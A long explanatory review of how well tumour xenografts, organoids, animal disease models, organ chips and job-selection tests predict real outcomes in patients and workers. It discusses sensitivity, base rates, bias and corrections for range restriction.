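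In the table below, negative predictive value is the share of patients who did not respond among those whose copies did not respond. The second row follows from the numbers of patients who responded.

| | Xenografts | Organoids |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the patient | 71% | 69% |
| Agreement from predicting "no response" every time | 54% | 67% |
| Sensitivity | 87% | 85% |
| Specificity | 58% | 60% |
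| Positive predictive value | 64% | 52% |
| Negative predictive value | 84% | 89% |

Whether 70% accuracy is good depends on how many patients respond to the treatment. If half respond, 70% is better than guessing, but if only 10% respond, predicting failure for everyone would be right 90% of the time.

By this standard the xenografts did fairly well, while the organoids barely beat a rule that needs no test. The organoids were still informative, since 52% of patients responded when their organoid did, compared with 11% when it did not. The correlation between copy and patient, calculated from the counts, is about 0.46 for xenografts and 0.43 for organoids. Both kinds of copy are better at identifying treatments that will fail than treatments that will work. Using them to rule out treatments could spare patients the side effects of a useless drug, but about one in seven of the patients who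 would have responded would not get the drug.

Some of the agreement may have nothing to do with the individual patient. For example, half the patients might take a drug that shrinks 80% of tumours in both mice and people, and the other half one that shrinks 20%. Pairing each patient at random with a mouse that carried someone else's tumour and received the same drug would then still give 68% agreement. The 411 pairs cover many drugs and cancers, so the pooled figure reflects both how well the mice predict their own patients' responses and how often each drug works in general. Comparing each patient with other people's copies on the same drug would separate the two.

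The comparison between xenografts and organoids is also indirect, because the two mostly came from different patients with different cancers. Xenografts made up 97% of the ovarian cancer pairs, and organoids made up 80% of the colorectal ones. Romero and colleagues recommend organoids for most personal drug testing because they are cheaper and spare animals. That is reasonable given the similar results, but growing both from the same tumours would allow a fairer comparison.

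#### The effect of study quality

Romero and colleagues checked each pair against six criteria, such as whether the publication reported all its pairs, whether researchers had confirmed that the copy came from the right tumour, and whether they had repeated the test at least three times. They rated the 220 pairs that met at least four criteria as having a low risk of bias. Agreement was about the same in these pairs as in the rest (72% versus 70% for xenografts, 66% versus 71% for organoids). Among the low-risk pairs, xenografts identified 95% of the patients who responded and organoids 73%.

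Quality seemed to matter more for predicting how long patients went before their cancer grew or they died. Patients whose organoids responded went a median of 11.3 months, compared with 3.4 months for the others, and the difference remained after adjusting for the type of cancer and treatment. Patients whose xenografts responded went 10.4 months, compared with 16.0 months for the others, although this difference was not statistically significant. In the low-risk xenograft pairs, patients whose xenografts responded went longer than the others, 9.5 months compared with 6.0.

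Romero and colleagues conclude that their criteria improve predictions, but the evidence for xenografts is weak. The P value of 0.04 came from a one-sided test and would be about 0.08 in the usual two-sided test, and the difference disappeared after the same adjustment. The organoid result is much stronger, but patients whose organoids respond may have milder cancers that would have progressed slowly on any treatment.

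#### Why another study found 87%

An earlier, often-cited study, *Patient-derived xenografts effectively capture responses to oncology therapy* (Izumchenko, Paz and colleagues, 2017), reported much better agreement. It compared the results of 129 treatments in 92 patients with those in their xenografts, and 112 (87%) agreed. Izumchenko and colleagues counted a stable tumour as a success, whereas Romero and colleagues required patients' tumours to shrink. By the looser definition, 64% of the treatments worked in patients, so predicting success every time would have been right for 64% of them. When the exact category had to match (complete response, partial response, stable or growing), agreement fell to 71%.

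The 92 patients were also a small part of the 578 whose tumours had grown in mice. According to the study, the other comparisons were missing for various reasons, and if any of these were related to the result, the 87% could be misleading. Several of the researchers worked for Champions Oncology, the company that made the xenografts, and one chaired its board.

### The newer organoid studies

Organoids look considerably better in *Patient‐derived tumor organoids exhibit high predictive accuracy and clinical promise across cancers* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 31 studies that estimated a sensitivity of 91% (95% confidence interval 83% to 95%) and a specificity of 79% (65% to 88%). Romero and colleagues searched only up to 2022, so better laboratory methods since then could explain part of the improvement.

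Another likely reason is the choice of cut-off. An organoid test gives a continuous score, and researchers must decide which scores count as "sensitive". Li and colleagues found no standard rule. Some researchers split their own patients at the median score, some used a fixed percentage of dead cells, and some picked the cut-off that best matched the patients' responses.

Choosing a cut-off after seeing the outcomes can make a useless test look informative. Suppose a study has five patients, the smallest number that Li and colleagues accepted. Two respond, and the organoid scores are random. Predicting that nobody will respond is right for 60% of patients. Choosing the cut-off that best fits the outcomes raises this to 72% on average. The bias shrinks as studies grow, but the median study in the review had only 13 patients. Li and colleagues recommend validating such cut-offs in separate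 groups of patients.

One of the larger studies in the review, a blinded study of 64 people with advanced colorectal cancer, had a different pattern from the pooled result. Organoid testing correctly predicted the outcome for 32 of the 34 patients who did not respond to chemotherapy but only 19 of the 30 who did, a sensitivity of 63%. A doctor relying on this test would have withheld chemotherapy from 11 patients it would have helped. The right cut-off depends on whether it is worse to miss a useful drug or to give a useless one, so a single pooled accuracy figure is a poor basis for choosing a cut-off.

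### Trials that use mice in place of patients

Researchers can also use a large collection of xenografts to estimate how often a drug will work across many patients. The best-known example is a 2015 study by Gao and colleagues at Novartis. According to Izumchenko and colleagues, it drew on 1,075 models from 15 types of cancer, tested more than 60 treatments and reproduced responses already known from clinical trials.

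Gao and colleagues used one mouse per tumour per treatment (Koga and Ochiai, 2019, *Systematic Review of Patient-Derived Xenograft Models for Preclinical Studies of Anti-Cancer Drugs*). This is an efficient way to estimate a response rate. Forty mice with forty different tumours represent the variety of patients better than forty mice with four tumours, since copies of the same tumour tend to respond alike. However, the result for any one tumour is unreliable, because a single mouse may respond unusually. Later trials often used two or three mice per tumour, and studies meant to guide a particular patient's treatment usually used five to ten.

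Gao and colleagues' results agreed with those of earlier trials, which is encouraging, but the trial results were already known. Evrard, Alcoser and colleagues (2025) made a more detailed comparison in *Preclinical NCI-MPACT* by repeating a disappointing clinical trial in mice.

#### The NCI-MPACT strategy in mice and patients

The US National Cancer Institute ran the original trial, NCI-MPACT, to find out whether doctors should choose drugs according to the mutations in a patient's tumour. It randomly assigned patients with certain mutations to a treatment that matched the mutation or to one that did not. The treatments were trametinib, everolimus, veliparib with temozolomide, and adavosertib with carboplatin. Of the 49 patients on matched treatment, one (2%) responded, and that patient was taking trametinib.

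Evrard and colleagues gave all four treatments to xenografts of 51 tumours, which no trial could do in a patient. They based the doses on those recommended for people. They counted a tumour as responding if treatment shrank it by at least 30% or at least doubled the time it took to quadruple in size.

| Treatment | Xenografts that responded |
|---|---|
| Veliparib with temozolomide | 11 of 50 (22%) |
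| Adavosertib with carboplatin | 2 of 47 (4%) |
| Trametinib | 2 of 46 (4%) |
| Everolimus | 0 of 46 |

The strategy performed poorly in both the mice and the patients. Of the 15 responses in mice, only one was in a tumour that the trial would have matched to that treatment. The 22% for veliparib with temozolomide does not contradict the trial, which closed that group early. Every patient with a relevant DNA-repair mutation also had a fault that the investigators believed would make the combination ineffective.

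This was a lenient test of the xenografts. The tumours came from other patients, so Evrard and colleagues could not calculate a correlation, and the trial's result was already known. The standard for the mice was also easier to meet, because a 30% fall in tumour volume is only about an 11% fall in diameter, and doctors usually require 30%. When nearly every treatment fails in patients, a test that predicts failure will agree with the trial whether or not it can recognise a drug that works.

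The mouse study was more useful for suggesting a better way to choose patients. Temozolomide damages DNA, and a protein called MGMT repairs that damage. Of the tumours with a chemical mark that tends to switch off the MGMT gene, 64% responded to the combination, compared with 11% of the others. At least three of the seven marked tumours that responded came from one patient, so the true difference is uncertain. Evrard and colleagues also warn that mice may process temozolomide differently from people, the same problem that made irinotecan look more effective than it was.

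### Tumours that fail to grow and copies that change

Many patients never get a usable copy. Izumchenko and colleagues implanted tumours from 1,163 patients and about half grew, with rates ranging from 85% for colorectal tumours to 30% for breast tumours. Drug testing began after an average of 16 weeks. Li and colleagues report organoid success rates ranging from 31% to 100%. If aggressive tumours grow more readily, results from the successful copies may be a poor guide to milder cancers.

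Decades ago, Fiebig's group found that its xenografts correctly predicted resistance in 96% of cases and response in 90%, but only 32 of 80 results were ready before the patient needed treatment. Fiebig concluded that the method would not be practical for choosing individual patients' treatment. Green and colleagues found the same delay in a recent Danish project, where a researcher said that about half of the patients whose organoids she had tested died before the results could help them.

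The small sample may also miss some of the tumour's genetic variety, and the copy may lose more if only some of the cells grow well in a mouse. *Advancing cancer research*, a review of colorectal xenografts, describes a study in which groups of cells that had been rare in the patient became dominant in four of nine xenografts. Only two xenografts kept all the original groups. If one of the lost groups was resistant to a drug, the drug would look more effective in the mouse than in the patient.

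The patient's tumour changes too. In Izumchenko and colleagues' study, xenografts correctly predicted 89% of treatment failures when the patient had received no other treatment since the sample was taken, but only 57% when the patient had. The patient's cancer had probably become resistant while the copy had not. The groups were small (18 and 28 failures), but a fresh biopsy seems worthwhile when the cancer returns.

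#### The dispute over genetic drift

Researchers disagree about how much a human tumour changes when it grows in mice. Human cells normally have two copies of most stretches of DNA, and cancers often gain or lose copies. In 2017, Uri Ben-David and colleagues reported that these copy numbers changed as xenografts grew and were transplanted from mouse to mouse, and that some of the changes were specific to tumours grown in mice.

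Woo and colleagues (2021), in *Conservation of copy number profiles during engraftment and passaging*, examined 1,451 samples from 509 xenograft models and the patients they came from. They found no systematic copy number changes caused by the mouse. Xenografts differed from the original tumours about as much as regions of one patient's tumour differ, and the changes did not particularly affect genes linked to cancer.

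Part of the disagreement was about measurement. Woo and colleagues found that estimates of copy number based on gene activity were much less precise than those based on DNA. Ben-David's group repeated its analysis with DNA data and still found that about 10% of the genome typically differed between a tumour and its xenograft (Hoge, Getz and colleagues, 2022, *DNA-based copy number analysis confirms genomic evolution of PDX models*).

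The remaining disagreement is largely about what counts as drift. Ben-David's group asked how much the DNA changes, while Woo and colleagues asked whether growing in mice changes tumours in a consistent way and whether the changes exceed the variation within a patient. A tenth of the genome could differ just because a small fragment happened to contain unusual cells, even if the mouse had no effect.

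For drug testing, the amount of altered DNA matters less than whether the alteration changes how the tumour responds. Evrard and colleagues saw one bladder tumour stop producing MGMT between its fourth and fifth passages. Temozolomide could then look effective in later mice when it would fail in the patient. Laboratories can reduce this risk by using early passages and checking the relevant genes and proteins before each experiment.

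### Has choosing treatment this way helped patients?

Wensink and colleagues distinguish *clinical validity*, whether a test's results match patients' responses, from *clinical utility*, whether using the test improves patients' outcomes. A clinically valid test can lack clinical utility if its results arrive too late or if none of the available drugs works.

No large randomised trial has shown that using organoids to choose treatment improves outcomes. Li and colleagues found 97 registered trials of organoid testing by June 2026, but only nine randomly assigned patients to organoid-guided or ordinary treatment. The registry listed one of the 97 as complete.

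The smaller studies conflict. Izumchenko and colleagues cite a pilot study in which 11 of 13 patients benefited from treatments chosen with xenografts. Li and colleagues summarise a colorectal cancer study in which six patients received experimental drugs that had worked on their organoids. All six got worse, two of them after a short period of stability. In a thyroid cancer trial, 8 of 15 patients responded to drugs chosen with organoids. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many would have responded to their doctors' usual choice.

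Li and colleagues also mention a study in which patients on organoid-guided treatment went longer before their cancer progressed than patients whose doctors chose the treatment. Such a comparison is convincing only if researchers assign patients at random before trying to grow organoids from their tumours. Otherwise the guided group includes only patients whose organoids grew and who lived long enough to get a result, while the other group may include people who were too ill to wait for one.

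A fair trial would also have to count patients whose test failed. Suppose guided treatment raises the response rate from 20% to 40%, but only half the patients get a result in time and the rest receive ordinary treatment. The response rate in the whole guided group would then be 30%, and the trial would need about four times as many patients to detect the smaller difference.

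## Animal studies against clinical trials in other diseases

In other diseases, too, animal results often fail to hold up in patients. Green's *Animal Models of Human Disease* describes two responses. Some researchers blame badly designed experiments and want to improve animal research, while others want to replace animals with other methods, such as human cell cultures. Precautions such as random assignment should make experiments more predictive if poor design is at fault, but they can't correct for an animal that is a poor model of the disease.

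### Stroke

Most strokes happen when a clot blocks an artery in the brain and the tissue beyond it starts to die. Researchers imitate this by blocking an artery in an animal's brain, usually a rat's. They give the animal a drug and later measure the volume of the dead tissue, called the infarct.

O'Collins, Macleod and colleagues (2006), in *1,026 Experimental Treatments in Acute Stroke*, collected results from about 3,500 papers. In experiments with a single blocked artery, treated animals did better than untreated ones in 62% of results. Doctors had given only 114 of the 1,026 treatments to stroke patients, so nobody knows whether the other 912 would have worked. This is missing from a common summary of the research, repeated in *Are researchers moving away from animal models*, that more than 1,000 drugs were tested in animals and not one helped patients.

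The 114 treatments tested in stroke patients were not clearly the best candidates. They shrank infarcts in animals by an average of 31%, compared with 24% for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. About half of them were reported in stroke patients before they were reported in an experiment with a blocked artery, so many of the human trials did not test a prediction from animal studies.

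Still, the drugs that reached large trials almost always failed. *Analysis of early phase and subsequent phase III stroke studies of neuroprotectants* found 46 large trials of treatments meant to protect brain tissue. In 43 there was no significant difference between the groups, in two the treated patients did worse, and in one, the first trial of a drug called NXY-059, they did better.

#### The failure of NXY-059

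NXY-059 neutralises free radicals, reactive molecules that damage cells. O'Collins and colleagues had identified it as one of the few treatments that did unusually well across a wide range of animal experiments. The company then ran a second, larger trial, SAINT II, to confirm the small benefit seen in the first. *NXY-059 for the treatment of acute ischemic stroke* (2007) reports that the trial enrolled 3,306 patients and that disability after 90 days did not differ between the drug and placebo groups.

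*Evidence for the Efficacy of NXY-059 in Experimental Focal Cerebral Ischaemia* re-examined the animal experiments. The drug reduced infarct size by an average of 43% in nine publications that measured it, but the benefit varied greatly with how researchers did the experiments.

| Feature of the experiment | Infarct reduction with it | Infarct reduction without it |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers assigned animals to treatment at random | 20% | 53% |
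| The person causing the stroke did not know which animals would get the drug | 25% | 54% |
| The animals had high blood pressure | 18% | 48% |

With only nine publications, these comparisons cannot separate the effect of one feature from other differences between laboratories. For example, two publications that did not name the anaesthetic reported a reduction of 4%, compared with 47% in the others. Leaving the anaesthetic's name out of a paper cannot make a drug less effective, so something else must explain the difference.

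*Empirical Evidence of Bias in the Design of Experimental Stroke Studies* (Crossley, Sena and colleagues, 2008) found smaller effects in a larger analysis, which combined 13 reviews of different treatments and covered 15,635 animals. When the person causing the stroke knew which animals would get the treatment, the infarct reduction was about 13 percentage points larger (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 26). That person may, even unconsciously, cause milder strokes in the animals due to be treated. Random assignment made a difference of 7 points, which was not statistically significant, and hiding the treatment from the person measuring the infarct made almost no difference.

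Most treatments in these reviews shrank infarcts by 30% to 40%, so a bias of 13 points is large but would not explain the whole effect. NXY-059 still shrank infarcts by 20% in the randomised experiments. Either the remaining bias was large or the drug helped the animals but not the patients.

Crossley and colleagues also found that effects were about 11.5 points larger in healthy animals than in animals with conditions such as diabetes or high blood pressure. This is a difference between the model and the patient, although they count it as a bias in study design. Even a perfectly blinded experiment would have this problem if it used healthy young rats. In SAINT II, 77% of patients had a history of high blood pressure, compared with 7% of the animals in the NXY-059 experiments.

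#### Treatment delay

The trial also differed from the experiments in timing. Half the animals received NXY-059 within 145 minutes, while patients in SAINT II received it an average of 228 minutes after their symptoms began. In rabbits, the drug improved behaviour when researchers gave it early, but not when they waited three or six hours, so the rabbit results may have predicted the failure quite well. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation shows that only 5% of animal-tested therapeutic interventions* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) mentions a similar gap for cardiac arrest, where animals received drugs after about 9.5 minutes and people after about 19.

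*Brain cytoprotection in acute ischemic stroke in the reperfusion era* therefore interprets SAINT II as showing only that one drug, at one dose and delay, did not help one group of patients, and not that free radicals are unimportant in stroke.

Animals and patients may also differ in a deeper, biological way. In most animal experiments, researchers reopen the artery before giving the drug, then measure how much of the remaining tissue it saves. *The dilemma of neuroprotection trials in times of successful endovascular recanalization* proposes that infarcts may grow differently in patients after doctors remove the clot. If a patient's infarct hardly grows after that, the drug has little left to save. Better blinding could not fix this, but choosing patients whose infarcts are still growing might.

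### Motor neurone disease

In motor neurone disease, the nerve cells that control muscles die, and most patients die within a few years. For a long time the standard animal model was a mouse with many copies of a faulty version of the human gene *SOD1*, which causes a rare inherited form of the disease. Several drugs extended the lives of these mice but failed in patients.

A research institute in Massachusetts tried to repeat the mouse results. Scott and colleagues (2008), in *Design, power, and interpretation of studies in the standard murine model of ALS*, reported testing more than 70 drugs in about 18,000 mice over five years. None of the drugs significantly extended survival, even though other laboratories had reported several of them as successes. Scott and colleagues concluded that most of the published benefits were probably noise.

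They also identified where the noise came from. Female mice live longer than males, littermates tend to die at similar ages, and some mice lose copies of the faulty gene and survive longer as a result. In a small experiment, a few extra females or mice with fewer gene copies in the treated group can look like a drug effect. If many laboratories run small experiments and publish mostly the successes, the published results will make useless drugs look effective.

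For these drugs, there is strong evidence that the experiments were at fault. A careful experiment in the same mice would have predicted that the drugs would fail, so their failure in patients did not contradict the mouse model.

That doesn't show that the mouse can identify a drug that works. Careful experiments have also failed to find a benefit from riluzole, which extends patients' lives by a few months. *Lack of Effect of Methylene Blue in the SOD1 G93A Mouse Model* found no benefit from methylene blue and suggests that the mouse may be a good model only of the inherited disease caused by *SOD1*. It also argues that chance and selective reporting are unlikely to explain why so many drugs worked in mice but not in people. The retests by Scott and colleagues are good evidence against that argument, but the mouse could still be valid only for a narrow range of cases.

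The drug tofersen fits this idea. It reduces production of the SOD1 protein, and it extended survival in rodents with a mutated *SOD1* gene. In 2023, US regulators provisionally approved it for the roughly 2% of patients with *SOD1* mutations. They relied on a surrogate endpoint, a blood marker of nerve damage, because the main trial had not shown a clear benefit to patients after six months.

### Repeating cancer experiments

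Cancer research has a similar problem with repeating results. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, led by the non-profit Center for Open Science, set out to repeat influential laboratory experiments, and Errington and colleagues (2021) reported on 50 of them, from 23 papers, in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*. The median effect was 85% smaller in the repeats than in the original papers. If a treatment had originally reduced tumour size by 2 standard deviations, the reduction in a typical repeat would be about 0.3.

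Some repeats may have failed because the new team lacked a skill or used slightly different materials. The original papers also left out details the team needed, and some laboratories did not help supply them. But a drug that works in only one laboratory is a poor candidate for widespread use in hospitals.

The project included experiments on cells as well as animals, and it did not compare any of the results with patients' outcomes, so it measured reliability rather than predictive validity. If a drug's effect shrinks by 85% when another laboratory repeats the experiment, the drug may never have had a strong effect in mice, and a weak result in patients need not be due to differences between mice and people.

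Other failures clearly come from the animal model. Natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug, worked in both animals and people, but Ineichen and colleagues point out that the animal studies missed a severe side effect. The side effect comes from a virus that rodents do not carry, so larger or better-blinded rodent studies could not have revealed it.

### Sepsis

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Many drugs that calmed this response in mice failed in patients. In 2013, researchers asked whether mice and people respond to severe inflammation in the same way.

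Seok and colleagues (2013), in *Genomic responses in mouse models poorly mimic human inflammatory diseases*, compared gene activity in blood cells from mice and people. The people had severe burns or other injuries, or were volunteers given a bacterial toxin, and the mice had similar conditions. The changes in gene activity in the two species were almost unrelated. Genes that became more active in people were about as likely to become less active in mice as more active.

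Takao and Miyakawa (2015) analysed the same data and reached the opposite conclusion in *Genomic responses in mouse models greatly mimic human inflammatory diseases*. They found that 77% to 93% of genes changed in the same direction in both species, compared with 47% to 61% in the earlier analysis.

The results differed mainly because the two analyses used different sets of genes. Seok and colleagues included every gene that changed significantly in people, whether or not it changed in mice, while Takao and Miyakawa included only genes that changed significantly in both species.

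The choice of which genes to count can greatly change the measured agreement between mice and people. Suppose 1,000 genes change in people. In mice, 300 of these also change clearly, and 255 of the 300 (85%) change in the same direction as in people. The other 700 show only tiny random changes in mice, and 350 of them match the direction in people by chance. Counting all 1,000 genes gives 605 matches, or about 61%, while counting only the 300 gives 85%.

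The two teams also used different statistics. Seok and colleagues reported squared correlations of at most about 0.09, or an ordinary correlation of 0.3. Takao and Miyakawa reported rank correlations of 0.43 to 0.68. Squaring made Seok and colleagues' result look weaker by comparison, and rank correlations are less sensitive to a few genes with extreme changes.

Seok and colleagues chose the better set of genes for judging how much of the human response the mouse reproduces, because leaving out the genes that did not change in mice removes many of the model's failures from the comparison. The mouse may still be useful for studying the part of the response that the two species share.

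A drug developer sees the mouse result first, so they need to know what share of the genes that change in mice also change in the same direction in people. Neither choice of genes gives this share, which is like a positive predictive value. If 1,200 genes in the example change clearly in mice, only 255 of them, or 21%, also change in the same direction in people. Even this figure would not show whether a drug that saves mice also saves patients, because it describes only gene activity.

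### Why an approval rate is not predictive validity

Reviews that cover many diseases seem to give contradictory results. Ineichen and colleagues combined 122 reviews of 367 treatments for 54 diseases. Of the treatments first tested in animals at least ten years earlier, 50% had been tested in people, 40% had reached a randomised trial and only 5% had gained regulatory approval. Yet the researchers also reported 86% agreement between positive results in animals and in people.

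The 86% is easy to misread as the share of treatments for which animals and people gave the same answer. It is actually a ratio, based on 62 treatments that each had at least five animal studies. For each treatment, the researchers compared the share of clinical studies with positive results with the share of animal studies with positive results, and then averaged across treatments. (The paper describes the ratio the other way up, but that would give a figure above 1, since 79% of the animal studies were positive and 62% of the clinical studies.)

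The ratio can be high even when animal studies don't distinguish good treatments from bad ones. Suppose 80% of animal studies are positive for every treatment. In people, all the studies are positive for half of the treatments, and 60% are positive for the other half. The human-to-animal ratios are 1.25 and 0.75, so their average is 1, which looks like perfect agreement. But the animal results are the same for every treatment, so they can't be used to predict which ones will do better in people.

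The ratio and the approval rate can both be correct because they measure different things. A clinical study counted as positive if its own researchers thought the treatment had helped, and many early studies were small and had no comparison group. In randomised trials, the share of positive results fell to 50%. Approval also requires the treatment to be safe enough, and someone has to pay for large trials and apply for approval. There may be no one willing to do that for a diet or a cheap old drug, even if it works.

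An earlier review shows the same pattern. *Animal to human translation* describes a study of 101 articles that reported promising new treatments based on animal experiments. Researchers had tested only 16 of the treatments in clinical trials, and 12 of these trials were positive. The success rate is 75% among the treatments tested in people and 12% among all 101, but neither figure shows how the other 85 would have performed in trials.

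An approval rate cannot measure predictive validity even when companies pursue every promising treatment. Suppose researchers test 1,000 treatments in animals, and 50 of them would work in people. If the animal test is perfect, only those 50 go on to human trials, and all of them win approval. If the test is useless and passes everything, all 1,000 go to human trials and the same 50 win approval. In both cases, 5% of the treatments tested in animals are approved, although the perfect test avoids 950 failed trials.

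*The 5% Problem*, a review of papers that cite Ineichen and colleagues, describes the 5% as the share of treatments that are approved after succeeding in animals. But Ineichen and colleagues counted all treatments tested in animals, including those that failed. A figure for successful treatments alone would be closer to a positive predictive value, though it would still depend heavily on the base rate.

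In the data, higher agreement does not go with higher approval either. For diseases of the heart and circulation, including stroke, the agreement ratio was 0.88 and the approval rate was 1%. For cancer, the ratio was lower, at 0.66, but the approval rate was 20%. The cancer figures are weak evidence because the ratio is based on only three treatments and the approval rate on 15.

Approval rates also depend on what counts as a success. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* followed 83 drugs that researchers had tested in small rodents with acute injuries and then in people. Only three (4%) were new drugs that regulators approved for the use tested in the animals. Another 29 (35%) had approval for a different use, including statins, which lower cholesterol. Those 29 approvals are almost no evidence of whether results in the injured rodents predicted results in people, but counting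 them would make animal research look much more successful.

Ineichen and colleagues found that for 31% of the treatments tested in people, the first animal study came after the first clinical study. Those animal results could not have been forecasts. Researchers may have run the animal studies to explain a clinical result they already had.

### Constructed tests that worked

One of the most successful tests in drug research reproduced only a small part of a disease. In the 1960s and 1970s, chemists looking for ulcer drugs gave rats histamine, which makes the stomach produce acid, and measured how well each compound blocked this effect. Histamine acts on the same receptor in rats and people, and reducing acid allows an ulcer to heal. The work led to cimetidine, which became a standard ulcer treatment.

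The rats didn't have ulcers, and nobody knew then that a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, causes most ulcers in people. The test worked because rats and people control acid in the same way, and because reducing acid helps ulcers heal, whatever caused them. The test did not predict safety. An earlier compound, metiamide, reduced acid in patients but caused a dangerous loss of white blood cells in some.

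The hepatitis C test resembled a patient even less. Researchers replaced the genes for the virus's outer shell with a gene for resistance to an antibiotic. They put this shortened version of the viral genetic material, called a *replicon*, into human liver cancer cells and added the antibiotic. Only cells in which the replicon kept copying itself survived. Researchers could then add a drug to these cells and measure how much viral material remained.

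The virus copies itself in a patient using the same machinery as the replicon, so a drug that stops the replicon has a good chance of stopping the infection if enough of it reaches the liver. Combinations of such drugs now cure more than 90% of patients. Researchers also used the replicon to discover drugs that act on NS5A, a viral protein whose role they did not understand well. But the replicon has no outer shell and cannot infect new cells, so they could not use it to find drugs that stop the virus from entering cells.

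Each of these tests needed to reproduce only one process. Stroke and sepsis involve many processes that interact and change from hour to hour, so it is much harder to find a process that a simple test can represent.

#### The liver chip

A newer test, the liver chip, predicts whether a drug will harm the liver rather than whether it will help patients. The chip is a small plastic device in which human liver cells grow beside blood vessel cells while liquid flows past them. In *Performance assessment and economic analysis of a human Liver-Chip for predictive toxicology*, Ewart and colleagues (2022) used 870 chips to test 27 drugs with known effects on the liver. The researchers running the chips did not know which drug was which. The chip identified 87% of the drugs that injure the liver and produced no false positives.

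Emulate, which makes and sells the chip, ran the study, and Scannell was one of its co-authors. The results may still be right, but an independent laboratory should repeat them with other drugs. The sample is also small. Even if ten of the drugs had been harmless and the chip had cleared all ten, its false alarm rate could still be as high as about 26%.

The choice of drugs also makes it hard to compare the chip with animal tests, because the harmful drugs had all passed those tests before reaching patients. A fair comparison would also include drugs that companies had dropped because they injured animals' livers, but nobody knows how many of those would have harmed people. The study shows that the chip can detect some dangers that animal tests miss, which is a good reason to use it alongside them, but not that it detects everything they do.

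### What regulators accept instead of animals

US law had effectively required animal tests before human trials since 1938. According to Green, the FDA Modernization Act 2.0, signed in December 2022, removed the strict requirement and allowed companies to use other laboratory methods. These can include cell cultures, organ chips and computer models. The act doesn't ban animal tests or require the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to accept any particular alternative, so a company still has to persuade the agency that its evidence is good enough.

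In 2024 the FDA accepted Emulate's liver chip into a programme for evaluating new drug development tools, before any decision to qualify it for a particular use. In April 2025 the agency published a plan to reduce animal testing, starting with antibody drugs. These often act on human proteins that differ from the animal versions, so animals can be an especially poor guide to their safety. The plan also encourages companies to use safety data from people who have taken a drug in other countries. In December 2025 the FDA proposed cutting back long toxicity studies in monkeys for some antibodies.

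European regulators have gone further for some narrow tests. For decades, manufacturers injected samples of medicines into rabbits to check for contaminants that cause fever. The European Pharmacopoeia, which sets quality standards for medicines, has dropped this test in favour of methods such as exposing human blood cells to a sample and measuring the chemical signals they release. These methods are far easier to validate than a replacement for a whole animal, because laboratories can add known contaminants to a medicine and check whether the test detects them.

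## Tests of people against behaviour in daily life and work

A drug that works in mice may fail in patients because the two species differ. Tests of people mostly avoid this problem, because the applicant who takes a job test is the same person who later does the job, and only the conditions and the outcome differ. Researchers also have far more data on people. The best-known xenograft study compared 39 drugs, whereas studies of one US government aptitude test covered about 77,000 workers.

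### How researchers validate a job test

In a *predictive* study, an employer tests applicants and later checks how well those it hired do the job, ideally without using the scores to hire, since that would restrict the range of scores among those hired. In a *concurrent* study, the employer tests people who already work there and compares their scores with supervisors' ratings. Concurrent studies are far more common. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) lists seven reviews in which at least 74% of the studies were concurrent.

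Current employees have less reason than applicants to exaggerate their virtues, so results from a concurrent study of employees might not hold for applicants. Fine (2025) compared existing customers with applicants at two large financial institutions, 5,822 people in all. The same test predicted the same outcome about equally well in both groups, even though the applicants tried to make a good impression. This is reassuring, but it may not hold for job applicants, because the people in this study were not applying for jobs.

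### From 0.51 to 0.31

The most widely cited estimates come from *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998), which summarised 85 years of research on 19 ways of choosing employees. Tests of cognitive ability, which measure general reasoning, had an estimated correlation of 0.51 with job performance.

The US Employment Service studied the General Aptitude Test Battery in hundreds of workplaces, and John Hunter analysed 515 of these studies in 1983. In jobs of medium complexity, test scores correlated 0.28 with supervisors' ratings. Correcting for noise in the ratings raised the correlation to 0.36, and also correcting for range restriction raised it to 0.51.

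Sackett and colleagues reject the last step. Hunter had no data on applicants, so he used the spread of scores among employees in all the jobs combined. From this he estimated that scores among the workers in a typical study were 67% as spread out as scores among applicants.

But the employers in these studies had not used the test to hire anyone. If a firm hires the top half of its applicants on a test, the spread of test scores among those hired falls to 60% of the original. If it hires the top half on an interview that correlates 0.5 with the test, the spread falls only to 92%. Sackett and colleagues found no correlation much above 0.5 between different kinds of selection method. A fall to 67% would require extreme selection, such as rejecting 95% of applicants using a method that correlated 0.8 with the test. In 264 later studies of the same test, the spread was 94% of the original.

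They therefore corrected most concurrent studies only for noise in the ratings. Combining the government studies with two European reviews gave a correlation of 0.31 for cognitive ability. The table shows the change for several methods. The last column gives the value that about 90% of true correlations should exceed, allowing for real differences between workplaces and jobs.

| Method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues | Low end of range |
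|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Assessment centre | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

In a *structured interview*, interviewers ask every applicant the same questions and score the answers by fixed rules. In a *work sample test*, applicants do part of the job. In an *assessment centre*, they complete several exercises, such as a group discussion.

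A correlation of 0.51 means that an employer who compares two random applicants and picks the one with the higher score will choose the better worker about 67% of the time. At 0.42 this falls to 64%, and at 0.31 to 60%. These differences are modest for one hire but add up over thousands. The choice of method also affects who gets hired, because the average gap between Black and White test takers is 0.79 standard deviations on cognitive tests and 0.23 in structured interviews.

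### The dispute over corrections

In a later article, *Revisiting the design of selection systems* (2023), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues discussed what employers should do differently. Several critics replied that the method had produced the lower figure for cognitive ability. *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* attributes the figure to the missing correction for range restriction and the mixing of simple and complex jobs, since cognitive tests predict better in complex ones.

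Both points are partly right, but not equally important. Leaving out Hunter's correction for range restriction accounts for 0.15 of the drop from 0.51 to 0.31. Including jobs of all complexities and adding other studies accounts for the remaining 0.05.

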